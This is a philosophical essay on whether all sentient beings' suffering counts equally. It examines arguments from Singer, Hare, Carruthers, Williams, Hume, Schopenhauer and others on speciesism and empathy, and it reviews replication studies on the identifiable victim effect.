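Singer calls a bias in favour of one's own species "speciesism", by analogy with racism. Even some of his opponents agree that species has no moral importance by itself. In the book chapter *Utilitarianism and Animal Suffering*, one of them, Peter Carruthers, imagines chimpanzees who master English, go to university and make close human friends. He also imagines discovering that some couples are infertile because humans are really two almost indistinguishable species that cannot interbreed. He argues that it would be absurd to say those chimpanzees mattered less than we do, and just as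 objectionable for the larger human species to deny rights to the smaller.

### Humans who lack the special capacities

Most people who give human suffering more weight appeal to reason, language or a sense of right and wrong, rather than to species membership itself. Singer replies that some humans lack these capacities too, including babies and people with profound intellectual disabilities. Philosophers have usually called this the argument from marginal cases, though "atypical humans" is a kinder phrase. If a capacity that no animal has makes suffering count for more, then the suffering of a human who lacks it counts for no more than an animal's. Almost nobody believes this about a baby with colic, so the capacity cannot be what makes human suffering count for more.

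The philosopher John Rawls tried to avoid this result by basing equality on what he called a range property. Some points inside a circle are nearer the centre than others, but all are equally inside it. In the same way, people may differ in their sense of justice and still be equal in having one. Singer objects that small children and some disabled adults have no sense of justice. Rawls included children by counting potential moral persons along with actual ones, which Singer regards as a device for making the theory fit what we already think. Rawls admitted that people with irreparable disabilities "may present a difficulty", but did not pursue the problem.

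The argument from atypical humans shows only that two beliefs are inconsistent, and a person can restore consistency by raising concern for the calf to the baby's level or by lowering concern for the baby to the calf's. *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality* (Steinbock 1978) reports that the philosopher Kevin Donaghy partly took the second option. He was content to say that killing a normally intelligent person is far more serious than killing someone with less intellect than an adult pig. Steinbock doubts that he would also say that killing the less intelligent person is less serious than killing the pig. Singer relies on this sort of reluctance. The belief that a disabled child's pain counts in full is firmer than almost any theory about why human beings are special, so it is reasonable, though not logically required, to give up the theory instead.

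### Hare's stronger version

R. M. Hare, Singer's teacher at Oxford, tried to reach equal concern without assuming human equality. He thought equal concern was built into the meaning of moral words. In his view, moral judgments are prescriptive, so anyone who sincerely accepts "I ought to do this" tells himself to do it. They are also universal. *Richard Hare*, an online introduction to his work, illustrates this with the faulty reasoning of someone who says that it is wrong for me to break a promise to you, but not for you to break the same promise to me with our roles reversed.

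The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* describes an example Hare used in 1963. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. B can decide to have A locked up. But if he says that he *ought* to, he commits himself to the principle that creditors in his position should imprison their debtors, and so to "Let C put me into prison". He will probably not want to say that. Hare thought the argument also worked if B owed nobody anything, since B would still have to accept prison for himself in the imaginary case where he was in A's place.

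Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981) turns this into an argument for counting everybody's suffering equally:

1. A moral judgment covers every case of the same kind, including the imaginary one in which I am the sufferer.
2. To judge that case rationally I must know what the suffering is like.
3. Suffering includes a desire to escape it. So I do not fully know what it is like unless I now want, just as strongly, that it should stop if I am the one who has it.
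4. The same goes for the desires of everyone else my action affects.
5. I can therefore accept only a judgment that gives all these desires the weight they would have if they were all mine.

If the walker wants to say that it is all right to leave the calf in the wire, he has to say it while wanting to be freed if he were the calf. His only opposing wish is to get on with his walk. Hare was even prepared to imagine being a stove, a mountain or a tree, but he thought the exercise pointless because he could not care what happened to him if he became such a thing. A calf, unlike these things, cares what happens to it.

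One reply comes from the person Hare called the fanatic, who believes so strongly that debtors deserve harsh treatment that he would accept prison if he were in debt himself. In 1963 Hare accepted that his argument did not defeat the fanatic. He later argued that an ideal is, for practical purposes, one more preference, so a fanatic who puts his own ideal above other people's stronger or more widespread desires is a kind of egoist. Someone who would truly rather go to prison than see debtors treated leniently is possible but unlikely.

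Ordinary people sometimes reason like the fanatic, which is a problem for Hare. Suppose that a judge sends a swindler to prison, knowing how much he will hate it. She imagines having committed the same fraud and sees that she would hate prison just as much, but still thinks she would deserve to go, even if the sentence deterred nobody. Hare has to treat her belief about desert as a desire and weigh it against the swindler's. She will say that she has no such desire, and that she was judging whether his desire to be free should decide the matter. The encyclopedia raises a more general doubt about how logic alone could dictate my attitude to a merely possible situation.

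*Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking* (Daskal 2019) concludes that Hare's premises are not enough to establish utilitarianism, but that a more modest argument of the same kind still puts important constraints on moral judgments. This seems right. Hare's test can identify the many people who would never accept a rule if they were the ones subject to it, but it does not show that the person making the judgment is confused.

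Hare admitted that his argument also doesn't reach someone who makes no moral judgments, such as B if he just says "I will put A into prison", without any "ought". He thought that anyone can escape the constraints of morality by declining to make moral judgments, and that this is why no "is" entails an "ought". In an unpublished paper from around 1950, Hare, who had been a prisoner of the Japanese, imagined himself as a camp interpreter trying to persuade the commander not to send sick men to work on the railway. He would make the commander see exactly what he was choosing, but could then only leave the choice to him.

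### Consistent rules that leave some sufferers out

Consistency is easier than it sounds, even for people who do moralize. According to Singer, Macbeth offers no moral justification at all when he admits that only ambition drives him to kill Duncan, because a moral reason has to be addressed to a larger audience than oneself. But Sidgwick's careful egoist can pass that test by saying that everyone ought to pursue their own good, a rule with no reference to any particular person.

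The same is true of "human suffering counts for more than animal suffering". Hare distinguished terms that pick out an individual, like "Socrates", from general ones like "man" and "Greek". A rule that uses only general terms is universal in his sense, however unfair it is. A rule that favours white people is universal too, so formal consistency does not even rule out racism. Ruling it out requires a premise about which differences between people matter, and the comparison between speciesism and racism depends entirely on such a premise.

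Singer concedes most of this. He writes that if philosophers describe the universal character of ethics minimally, the description is compatible with theories that cannot all be true. If they describe it more fully, critics will accuse them of smuggling in their own moral beliefs. So he claims only that universality gives us a place to start. He imagines a forager who has never had a moral thought and finds a tree full of fruit. At first she considers only her own preferences. Once she begins to think ethically, she can't count them for more just because they are hers, so she weighs everyone's. She might claim a right to the fruit because she found it. But if her only reason for that claim is that she prefers it, the claim is one more preference to weigh alongside everyone else's.

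This shifts the burden of proof, much as Nagel did with the burn patients. Someone who simply prefers his own species has to weigh that preference against the pig's wish to be left alone, while someone who says he has a reason for favoring his species must give it, as several philosophers have tried to do.

### Capacities that might make suffering count for more

Steinbock agrees that the pain is normally enough to make pulling a cat's tail wrong, and that the cat's inability to reason is irrelevant. But she denies that the cat's pain counts as much as a person's equal pain. She mentions three relevant differences between humans and other animals. Humans are responsible for what they do. They can act for moral reasons, such as the thought that pain is bad no matter who has it, but nobody can persuade rats that they are being unjust. And humans want to direct their own lives, so slavery is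 an affront even to a slave who is treated well, whereas owning a horse is not an affront to the horse.

The desire to direct one's own life is an interest, so equal consideration already takes account of it. Responsibility bears on whether to blame someone, and reciprocity bears on whether to make a bargain with him, but it is much harder to see why either should affect how much his toothache matters. Dentists give anaesthetic even to people who seem never to act for moral reasons.

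Steinbock has two further arguments. The first responds to the slave society example. She says we can reject a hierarchy based on degrees of intelligence and still require a minimum level of intelligence for a privileged position. This is a fair point, but Singer's question to Rawls applies here too. If the capacity matters so much, why should having more of it make no difference above the minimum?

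Steinbock's other argument starts from Singer's concession that it is rational to value the life of a normal human being above the life of an animal. Steinbock replies that people need to be free of suffering to use the capacities that make their lives valuable, so anyone who values those lives more must also regard human suffering as worse. Human suffering often is worse because it disrupts more. A week of migraine may keep a composer from writing a symphony, while a cow would only miss a week of grazing. But then their interests in avoiding the migraine are not alike, and Singer can agree that the composer's migraine is the greater loss. Steinbock needs to show that human pain counts for more even when it disrupts nothing extra, and this argument does not show that.

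She admits that she has no concrete, morally relevant difference to justify experimenting on a chimpanzee rather than on a human being with less ability to reason. She appeals instead to feelings. Disabled people depend on our care, and when we see them we think, "That could be me", whereas it makes no sense to think that one might have been born a monkey. The American philosopher Shelly Kagan later proposed a similar principle, which gives greater weight to beings who are persons or could have been persons. A sceptic may ask why what might have happened to someone should affect how much their pain matters now. Kagan also questioned Singer's comparison between speciesism and racism. Singer replied in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* that Kagan had misunderstood the argument and that the two biases are parallel in important respects.

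### The human point of view

The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought it was a mistake to demand that a capacity justify moral concern. In his lecture "The Human Prejudice", he defended the idea that it matters morally whether a creature is human. The University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice* quotes his summary that philosophers who call this idea a prejudice are trying "to project human attitudes onto the universe".

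Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, explains and defends Williams's lecture. Williams held that nothing is important from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. We value language and culture because they matter to us, and human beings matter to us too. On his view, a philosopher who replaces "human" with "rational" or "sentient" has only picked something else we care about, with no deeper justification. Williams also thought that "it's a human being" works differently from the reasons racists have usually given. Racists tend either to discriminate without saying why or to make false claims about intelligence, whereas people who favor humans openly give "it's a human being" as their reason and feel no need to justify it further.

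Williams illustrated loyalty to the human species by imagining wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would go better if they painlessly removed our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. He suspected that people who reject this loyalty might have to help the aliens. Anyone who would resist without first checking the aliens' reasoning has some of this loyalty.

Williams also attacked the idea of an impartial observer who takes on everyone's suffering equally. He thought such an observer would find it unendurable and want to annihilate the planet. Singer replied that he had never wanted only to reduce suffering, and that an observer who also took in the world's pleasures would have no such wish. Grau answers that the pleasures would not console anyone who felt all that pain. He may be right, but a nurse can treat ten patients' pain as equally important without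 feeling any of it. Williams's objection is therefore stronger against Hare, who thought that fully knowing another's suffering requires sharing its force, than against Singer, whose principle is about how much weight to give suffering.

In *Bernard Williams*, Jeff McMahan, a former student of Williams, accepts that special ties give us reasons, and that he has a much stronger reason to save his own child from harm than to save a stranger. But he thinks it would be absurd to conclude that his reason not to kill the stranger is much weaker than his reason not to kill his child. So if belonging to the same species is a tie, it may justify helping a human being before an animal with similar mental capacities, but it doesn't justify tormenting the animal when we would never torment the human being. McMahan adds that the tie is weak, closer to sharing a race than to being someone's parent.

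His distinction is convincing, and it limits what Steinbock's examples show. She says that she would probably feel guilty if she fed her beloved dog and let a strange child go hungry, and that most people would feel the same. But this case is about whom to help, and it doesn't settle whether the dog's pain is any less of a reason not to hurt it. Williams thought that loyalty to our species was compatible with sympathy for others. In his view, we already have reasons to extend our sympathies to animals, and these reasons come from human life, not from a theory that requires us to care equally.

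### A contract between rational agents

Carruthers asks what "morally irrelevant" means. In his example, two women are watching a tennis match. Who wins is irrelevant to Tania, who only wants to see good tennis, but highly relevant to Teresa, who has a large bet on the result. Relevance depends on one's point of view, so we need an account of the moral point of view before we can say whether rationality is relevant to morality.

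Carruthers says that Singer takes the view of an impartial observer who sympathises with everyone, from which only feelings and desires could matter. Carruthers is a contractualist, and thinks of morality as a set of rules that rational agents could not reasonably reject. Such agents would insist on equal consideration for one another, since none would accept a rule that discounted their own interests. This explains why the educated chimpanzees count, but it leaves out the calf, which cannot accept or reject rules. Singer's argument therefore has no force against a convinced contractualist.

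This is correct as a claim about logic, and it is the clearest proof that consistency alone doesn't establish step 3. Contractualists still have to explain why babies have rights. Carruthers replies that rational agents would grant direct rights to every human being, because drawing a line among humans would be dangerous and socially unstable, and would weaken our natural sympathy with human suffering. On this account, a baby has rights because of what would happen to everyone else if it didn't, which is a strange reason to relieve its pain.

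Carruthers thinks common sense supports his view, and he offers a thought experiment to show it. Saul, a sadist, perpetually tortures several creatures in his dungeon, one of them human, and you can free only one. The human is old and suffers no more than the others, and the torture leaves none of them able to think. If equal suffering counts equally, you may choose at random. Carruthers thinks it would be unforgivable to rescue any creature other than the human, even if the human is severely disabled.

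Many people will agree with him. But this case is also about whom to help, so a tie to our own species, if there is one, could explain their judgment even if the suffering counts equally. The case can also be used against Carruthers. Suppose the dungeon contains only dogs. Most of us would think that we ought to free one if we could, and that we would owe this to the dog. Carruthers accepts duties concerning animals but thinks that animals have no moral standing, so he must say that we don't owe it to the dog. That conclusion is at least as hard to believe as any he objects to in Singer's view.

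### Interests without feelings

The remaining objection is that equal concern for everyone who can suffer may be too narrow. In *Is Animal Liberation Speciesist?*, a review of the 2023 edition of Singer's book, Joseph Moore argues that in almost fifty years Singer has never properly defended the claim that only beings with feelings have interests. Aristotle thought that it was good for any living thing to do well what its kind does. On this view, sunlight and water are good for a plant, and a bright, hot, dry place is bad for a mushroom. Moore asks why, if like interests count alike, the interests of plants and mushrooms don't count too. He thinks stopping at animals looks like "kingdomism".

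The philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster argued in 1978 that being alive is enough for moral consideration. He suggested that feeling evolved because it helps organisms stay alive, so it would be odd if feeling mattered but the life it serves did not. A defender of Singer can answer that how a thing arose does not determine its value. For example, music may have begun as a way to keep rowers in time, but that doesn't mean it is valuable only for that purpose.

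In the comments under Moore's review, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that rain is "bad for" a laptop in much the way that drought is "bad for" a houseplant. Both are damaged, but no one is worse off. He says we can imagine being a pig on a factory farm, but a mushroom has no point of view to imagine. Moore replies that rain is bad for the laptop only because it is bad for the owner, while a plant can flourish whether or not it is useful to us. He adds that this test of imagination might also exclude bats, since we can't imagine being one.

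Moore has a point about laptops, but the comparison with bats fails. There is something it is like to be a bat, even though we cannot imagine it, whereas as far as anyone knows there is nothing it is like to be a mushroom. For the same reason, Hare thought it idle to wonder about being a tree. This argument will not satisfy someone who, like Goodpaster, thinks that a thing's good can matter even if it makes no difference to how anything feels, and no appeal to consistency will settle that disagreement.

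Moore points out that Singer's practical conclusion still holds without the claim that only feeling beings have interests. Singer could say instead that avoiding pain is at least one interest that counts. We already think it wrong to inflict needless suffering on people, and many animals can suffer too. Plants may also have a claim on us, but that would not weaken the claim of animals.

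## Can empathy supply the reason to care?

The walker can follow every argument so far, find no mistake in them, and still leave the calf in the wire. If he had pitied it, he would have gone back without asking for an argument. So perhaps the reason to care comes from feeling rather than reasoning.

Empathy could play three roles in such a view. It might move people to help. It might show them something true about the sufferer that indifferent people miss. Or it might define what is right, so that leaving the calf is wrong because a fully empathic person would not do it. Hardly anyone doubts that empathy sometimes moves people, but envy and boredom do too, and few people would call them a foundation for morality. To support the suffering principle, empathy has to either reveal something about the sufferer or set the standard for what is right.

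### Hume's strings

Hume, in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a section of the *Treatise*, says that feelings pass between people as motion passes between strings wound to the same pitch. He called this "sympathy", but he meant roughly what is now called empathy. In his account, we perceive only the causes of another person's feeling or its effects, such as a groan, and infer the feeling from them. Our idea of the feeling then becomes so lively that it turns into the feeling itself. His example is surgery, which was then done without anaesthetics. Seeing assistants lay out bandages and heat irons would fill him with pity and terror before the operation began.

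Hume also uses sympathy to explain why we approve of kindness that doesn't benefit us. We share the pleasure of the people who benefit, so we like the character that benefits them.

Hume saw an objection to basing moral approval on sympathy. People sympathise more with acquaintances than with strangers, and more with their countrymen than with foreigners, yet they approve equally of the same virtue in China and in England. He answered that people correct for their position. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but nobody concludes that it has become less beautiful. Likewise, a man may feel more warmly towards his own diligent servant than towards Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history, but he realises that Brutus would move him more if he were as close. So when we judge someone's character, we take up "steady and general points of view". We set aside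 our own interests and sympathise with the people who deal with that person.

Hume's reason for making the correction is practical. People who judged only from their own positions would constantly contradict one another and could hardly hold a conversation. This is a good reason to share a moral vocabulary, but a much weaker reason to act on it. Hume himself wrote that when our feelings won't change we correct only our language, and that people seldom "heartily love what lies at a distance from them".

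The walker can therefore take the general point of view, agree that it is callous to leave a calf in barbed wire, and still leave it there. In *Morality with Humean foundations*, Erwin (2008) tries to show that a Humean theory can make moral demands apply to people whatever their attitudes. But by itself, Hume's correction explains only why the rest of us would disapprove of the walker. It is also a way of judging character, and it has no rule for weighing one creature's pain against another's.

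### Schopenhauer's compassion

Arthur Schopenhauer set out his theory of compassion in an essay he submitted to the Royal Danish Society of Sciences. He thought moral philosophers should find actions of genuine moral worth and identify the motive behind them. He argued that they should not tell people what they ought to do, because "ought" made sense only in a theology with a God who gives orders.

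He found that motive by elimination:

1. Every action ultimately aims at somebody's welfare or harm, either the agent's own or someone else's.
2. An action that aims at the agent's own welfare has no moral worth, even if the benefit he wants is a good name or a place in heaven.
3. People have only three basic motives: egoism, malice (which aims at another's harm) and compassion.
4. Some actions do have moral worth, so these must come from compassion.

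Schopenhauer supports the last step with the examples of poor people who return lost property when nobody could have found out if they had kept it, and of Arnold von Winkelried, the Swiss hero who asked his comrades to look after his wife and children, then gathered an armful of enemy spears into his body. He distinguishes two degrees of compassion. The weaker keeps a person from causing harm, and he derives justice from it. The stronger moves a person to help. Together they yield the principle that one should harm nobody and help everyone as far as one can, which Schopenhauer offers as a description of how good people act.

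The doubtful step in this argument is from "another's welfare is my aim" to "I feel compassion". Schopenhauer says that I can directly desire another person's good only if I suffer with him. Suppose a nurse at the end of a long shift feels nothing for anyone but still turns a patient over to prevent bedsores. Her aim is his welfare, not her wages or reputation, so the act has moral worth by Schopenhauer's own test, even though she is not suffering with him. Schopenhauer partly allows for such cases when he admits that compassion often comes too late to help. He says that good people therefore live by firm principles, which he compares to a reservoir that stores what flows from a spring. Such principles can evidently guide people even when they feel no compassion.

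Schopenhauer wanted to explain how another person's pain can move me at all. The Italian writer Cassina had suggested that we momentarily imagine ourselves in the sufferer's place. Schopenhauer objected that we never lose sight of the fact that the other person is the one in pain. He called compassion the great mystery of ethics and looked to metaphysics to explain it. Kant had taught that space and time belong to our way of perceiving and not to things in themselves. Schopenhauer reasoned that things can be many only by occupying different places or times. He concluded that beneath the appearances there is a single being, present in everything that lives. On this view, a compassionate person recognises himself in the sufferer, and the egoist is under an illusion when he thinks that other people are wholly separate from him. Śāntideva had also challenged the boundary between self and other,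 but he denied that either person has a lasting self.

If Schopenhauer is right, compassion both moves people and involves seeing how things are. Marshall (2017) argues in *Schopenhauer and Non-Cognitivist Moral Realism* that this view makes Schopenhauer a moral realist, even if he thought moral judgments were not beliefs.

Few philosophers now accept Schopenhauer's metaphysics. Things can be many without being anywhere, as numbers are, and if we know nothing about things in themselves, as Kant held, then we don't know that they are one. Even if they were, that might not help. Ingmar Persson, in a 2021 book on compassion that Marshall (2022) reviews in *Morality from Compassion*, finds the idea "downright incomprehensible". He adds that unless the unity joined different subjects' consciousnesses, it would not explain how one being's feelings could reach another. The metaphysics also creates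 a problem for Schopenhauer's own ethics. If the walker and the calf are really the same being, then the walker is looking after himself when he frees the calf, and Schopenhauer had said that such acts have no moral worth.

### The wombat in the trap

Colin Marshall, a philosopher at the University of Washington, has tried to keep the idea that compassion gets something right without the claim that all individuals are one being beneath appearances. He imagines two men who come across a wombat with its leg in a steel trap. The sight pains Rahman, and he wants to help. Rupert feels no distress and steps back to watch out of curiosity. Both men know that the wombat is in pain, but Marshall thinks Rupert is missing part of reality because he is not "in touch" with the pain.

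To be in touch with a property of a thing, a person must have an experience that presents the thing and reveals the property, and the thing must have that property. A woman who sees a red rose as grey is not in touch with its redness. Even if the tip of her nose looked rose-red to her whenever she faced the rose, she would not be in touch with the rose's redness, because her experience would present her nose as red and the rose as grey.

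To show that this kind of contact is worth having, Marshall describes Leila, who has lost her sight. In one version, she knows the layout of a studio and can imagine it accurately. In another, she has learned echolocation, as some blind people have, and experiences where things are from their echoes. Marshall would rather be the second Leila, and thinks no amount of further information would fully make up for what the first one lacks. Marshall compares this lack to losing a friend, whom a new friend does not replace, rather than a mass-produced toy.

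To explain how a feeling in Rahman could reveal a wombat's pain, Marshall draws on theories that treat pain as a kind of command. The wombat's pain amounts to "change this state in your foot", and Rahman's feeling amounts to "change that state in that foot". The two match because they have the same aim. When Marshall once got his neck stuck in the closing doors of a New York subway car, several strangers jumped up to help. They wanted what he wanted, which was to get his head free. A sadist enjoying the sight would not have had a feeling that matched Marshall's. Since the matching feeling includes an urge to help, Marshall concludes that among people who act on their feelings, only the compassionate are in touch with others' suffering.

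He then adds a principle he calls Bad Enough: if everyone who was in touch with a thing would be averse to it, that thing is objectively bad. He thinks this is true by virtue of our concepts, though not obviously so. Nobody could be in touch with certain pains without being averse to them, so those pains are objectively bad. By contrast, some people like raw kale and others don't, and nothing about the kale makes either group wrong.

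Marshall seems to have in mind people like the walker, who knew how bad the calf's agony was and still did not care. If the walker asks what he has missed, Marshall can answer that knowing about a pain is not the same as being in touch with it, but critics have found several gaps in this answer.

One gap concerns a third onlooker, Ruphurt, who feels in his own healthy leg exactly what the wombat feels in its trapped one. He may well want a painkiller more than he wants to free the wombat, like the boy who heard his frightened sister and pulled a pillow over his head. Marshall says that Ruphurt is like the woman with the red nose, because his experience presents the wrong leg as hurting. But Marshall concedes that a command cannot be accurate by itself, since "Salute the general!" is neither true nor false. Rahman's feeling counts as accurate only as part of a description, such as "to do what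 the wombat's pain demands, you must change that state". If a belief can connect Rahman's feeling to the wombat, then Ruphurt's belief that this is how it feels to the wombat can connect his. He would then be in touch with the pain, perhaps more fully than Rahman, without any urge to help.

Another objection involves an imaginary drug, the Intention-Stopper, which lets people feel compassion but prevents them from acting on it. Someone who took it would stay in touch with reality and avoid the sacrifices. To explain why he should refuse it, Marshall needs a further reason for people to act on what they feel, because being in touch with reality does not provide one. Compassion may also be a poor match for agony, since several psychological studies suggest that the feelings that lead people to relieve suffering are often slightly pleasant.

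The philosopher Joshua Blanchard worries that Marshall gets the order of explanation backwards. A person would have little reason to want a faculty that made him acutely aware of the number of blades of grass on his lawn. Contact with suffering is worth more because suffering matters morally, so the value of that contact can't explain why suffering matters. Blanchard allows that Marshall's may still be the best available answer to why we should be moral.

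Blanchard's worry weakens Marshall's answer to the walker but does not affect Bad Enough, because that principle is about how people in touch with a pain would react, not whether being in touch with it is worthwhile.

The trouble with Bad Enough is that if being in touch with a pain requires a state that demands an end to it, then it is trivial that everyone in touch with it is averse to it. Concluding that the pain is "objectively bad" takes a bridge premise. That premise is reasonable and about as hard to deny as Nagel's, but a person could accept everything Marshall says about wombats and still deny it.

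### Empathy as the standard of right

The American philosopher Michael Slote thinks that moral approval and disapproval consist of empathic reactions to how people act. We feel warmed when we see someone act with warm concern for others, and we feel a chill when we see someone act coldly. On his view, "right" and "good" refer to whatever in people's conduct warms us, much as "red" refers to whatever gives us the experience of red. These reactions are to the agent and not to the victim's pain, because otherwise we would also have to blame boulders and hurricanes when they hurt people.

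In *Reply to Noddings, Cottingham, Driver, and Baier*, Slote (2010) judges everyone by the standard of fully developed empathic concern, including people who lack it. On this view, a man who neglects his daughter because he is busy with a second marriage still has an obligation to her, though he has no wish to meet it. Even a psychopath has obligations, though he cannot fully understand them, just as a blind person cannot fully understand true statements about redness.

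The philosopher John Cottingham asked how someone else's actual or possible feelings can have authority over me. Slote replied that he does not claim any rational authority for moral norms, and that he can't make clear sense of the idea that fully empathic feelings "ought to be felt". This concedes a lot, because the walker can agree that a fully empathic person would go back for the calf and still walk on.

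Pauer-Studer (2015), in *Moral Sentimentalism and the Normativity of Empathy*, objects that Slote's theory describes how a judge reacts to other people's warmth or coldness, but does not help an agent who has to decide what to do and so must ask whether her own warmth is appropriate. She also thinks that the comparison with "red" shows at most that if warm feelings cause an experience of rightness, then that is what the experience is. It does not show that whatever warms us is right.

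Empathy is often misplaced. I may warm to a man who is kind to me and my friends but has ignored other people's rights. I may pity someone who is suffering only because a person he mistreated has turned on him. Skilled manipulators can produce such feelings on purpose, and some feminist philosophers worry that an ethics of empathy encourages women to deny themselves for others. Pauer-Studer concludes that empathy cannot be the standard for judging whether empathy is appropriate. She prefers Hume's account, in which the agent can examine her own sentiments from a general point of view.

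Slote could reply that empathy is incomplete in these cases, and that a fully empathic observer would also feel for the people whose rights the charming man ignored. He says something similar about a member of the Mafia who feels worse about forgetting to take his child to the circus than about the killing of strangers. But then we need to know when empathy is complete. Slote's evidence is that fully developed concern matches our considered moral judgments. If we identify the fully empathic person by checking his reactions against those judgments, we are relying on the very judgments that empathy was supposed to ground.

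### What the experiments found

In 1995 the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues played students an interview with Sheri Summers, a fictional ten-year-old with a terminal illness. She was on the waiting list of a charity that made dying children's last years more comfortable. The researchers asked some students to listen objectively and others to imagine how Sheri felt. All of them could then move her up the list, ahead of children who needed help more or had waited longer. About a third of the objective listeners moved her, compared with nearly three-quarters of those who had imagined her feelings.

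In a companion experiment, some students favoured a person they felt empathy for, but they agreed with the other students that doing so was less fair and less moral. So empathy changed what they did without changing what they thought was right. This fits Hume's view better than Slote's, and it suggests that people have some way besides empathy of telling what is fair.

Many more studies concern charity, especially the identifiable victim effect, a greater willingness to help a definite person than an unspecified one in equal need. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a victim or helping the victim*, found the effect even when donors learned nothing about the victim. In their laboratory, people gave more to compensate participants who lost money if the losers had already been picked at random than if they were about to be. Kogut and Ritov reported in *The identified victim effect* (2005)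 that identification increased giving to a single victim but made essentially no difference for a group, and that people also felt the most distress over a single identified victim. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) told people about the discrepancy. Those people gave less to identified victims and no more to the others, so giving fell overall.

Recent attempts to repeat these results have mostly failed. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the 2007 study, by Maier and colleagues. They found that identifying the victim explained none of the variation in giving, with a margin of error that allowed for at most 0.3 per cent. FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect* lists one attempt to repeat the 2005 study, by Majumder and colleagues, which also failed.

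Majumder and colleagues repeated the experiment and analyzed responses from 1,835 Americans, compared with just over a hundred Israeli students in the original. Participants read about either one child or eight who would die without an expensive drug. Some learned the children's names and ages and saw their pictures, and others did not. Everyone then said how much of an imagined five dollars they would give. The average was around three dollars, and neither identifying the children nor changing their number made a reliable difference. The five-dollar limit may have hidden some differences, since many people offered the full amount. But an earlier review by Lee and Feeley of 41 results from 22 experiments had also found only a very weak effect, with a correlation of 0.05. After Maier's team corrected for the tendency of journals to publish positive results, almost no effect remained.

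People may still feel more for an identified victim. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024), pictures and descriptions of a child raised people's emotions in several experiments but did not raise the amount they were willing to donate. In one experiment, a letter from parents to a child who had died of cancer raised emotions and lowered donations.

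In the study by Majumder and colleagues, participants offered less for children with Russian names and nationality than for American children, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and reported correspondingly less sympathy and compassion for them. They also offered no more to save eight children than to save one. Under the suffering principle, nationality should make no difference, and the number of children should make a large difference if suffering adds up.

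### Prinz, Bloom and the charge of bias

The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued in 2011 that morality does not need empathy. Most people think that a surgeon may not kill a healthy man to transplant his organs into five dying patients. If they judged by empathy alone, he suggested, they should side with the five, whose combined plight arouses more empathy. Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight that lights up one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. He recommends what he calls rational compassion, which means calmly working out how to do the most good.

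The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who was persuaded by Bloom, gives an example from her own life in *Empathy is not a good basis for ethics*. She spent time and money protesting against the first Gulf War but did not cry over it, because she couldn't imagine being a conscript under bombardment in a desert. The attacks of September 11th made her cry, because as someone from Chicago she knew more or less how New Yorkers felt. Her moral assessment did not match these emotional reactions, and she was mortified at how much went on memorials in New York compared with what went to the far greater numbers of people dying in Afghanistan and Iraq.

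The failed replications weaken part of this case, since the preference for a single vivid victim was among its best-known supports. The preference for people like ourselves is harder to dismiss. Slote would deny that all of this partiality is bias. He thinks it is worse to ignore someone whose trouble we can see than someone whose trouble we only hear about. He would have us rescue miners who are trapped now instead of spending the same money on safety equipment that would save more lives later, unless the equipment would save enormously more. Many people share his view about the miners. But it would be strange to defend favoring the American children over the Russian ones in this way, since the Russian children were no further from the participants' sight.

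Anyone who calls empathy biased must already have a standard that it fails to meet. Bryson says her standard is that all lives matter. Prinz and Bloom need a standard too, and they did not get it from feelings of empathy.

### What corrects empathy

Persson broadly agrees with Prinz and Bloom that empathy is biased, but he does not think we should give it up. Our concern for ourselves is biased too, since we care too much about this week and too little about next year, but we correct it by thinking about next year instead of abandoning it. Persson proposes that morality should rest on "reflective empathy", in which reason directs the motives that empathy provides. Marshall reports that Persson thinks imagining another's suffering is enough to produce a wish to relieve it, whereas malice requires some earlier dislike of the victim. Marshall also points out that Schopenhauer would have been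 suspicious of reflective empathy, because he denied that reason can correct compassion.

Reason can correct empathy in two ways, with very different implications. The first is by supplying facts. A cook who learns that crabs probably feel pain when they go into boiling water may start to feel for them, and a donor who reads about a famine abroad may picture it as if it were in the next street. This resembles Hume's example of a beautiful face seen from twenty paces, which we judge by how it would look up close. The cook and the donor come to feel what they would have felt if they had been better placed, without needing a new moral premise.

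But some differences in feeling remain even when people are well placed. Someone may stand beside a trapped rat and a trapped puppy, know that they are in equal pain, and pity only the puppy. If he says that his pity for the rat is too weak, he is applying the rule that equal suffering counts equally, not adding facts, and the correction has the same source as step 3 of the argument. Persson would say that practical rationality requires the rule, but he faces the same difficulties that Singer and Hare met in trying to show this.

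So whatever corrects empathy is the better candidate for a foundation of morality. Empathy may still be indispensable in practice. Perhaps only someone who had felt for another creature would have thought of the rule, and few people would follow it for long without some fellow feeling. In Schopenhauer's image, compassion fills the reservoir of principles. But this would explain how people come to care and keep caring, not what reason they have to care.

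Suppose the walker does feel a rush of pity and climbs the fence, but the feeling goes when he is halfway across the field. If his pity was his reason for helping, he no longer has a reason and may as well go back to the path. Most people would say he should keep going because the calf is still in the wire. Anyone who agrees thinks that the reason came from the calf's pain and that the pity only made him notice it.

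## Do all sentient beings have an equal capacity to suffer?

If the calf's pain is the walker's reason to go back, it matters how much pain a calf can feel, and how much a fly on its wound can. The fly may feel something, but hardly anyone would guess that its worst suffering is as bad as the calf's.

The claim that all sentient beings have an equal capacity to suffer is almost certainly false. Nervous systems differ so much that they are very unlikely to all produce pain of the same maximum intensity. People who make the claim usually mean that all sentient beings have equal moral status. That could be true even though their capacities differ, but it needs a defence, because it bases equal status on a capacity that beings have unequally.

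### The basis of equality

Philosophers call this the problem of the basis of equality, and they first discussed it in relation to human beings. Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, calls it the "Singer Problem" because Singer raised it against people who rank humans above animals for their intelligence. If greater intelligence gives an ordinary woman higher moral status than a chimpanzee, it should also give a gifted physicist higher moral status than the woman.

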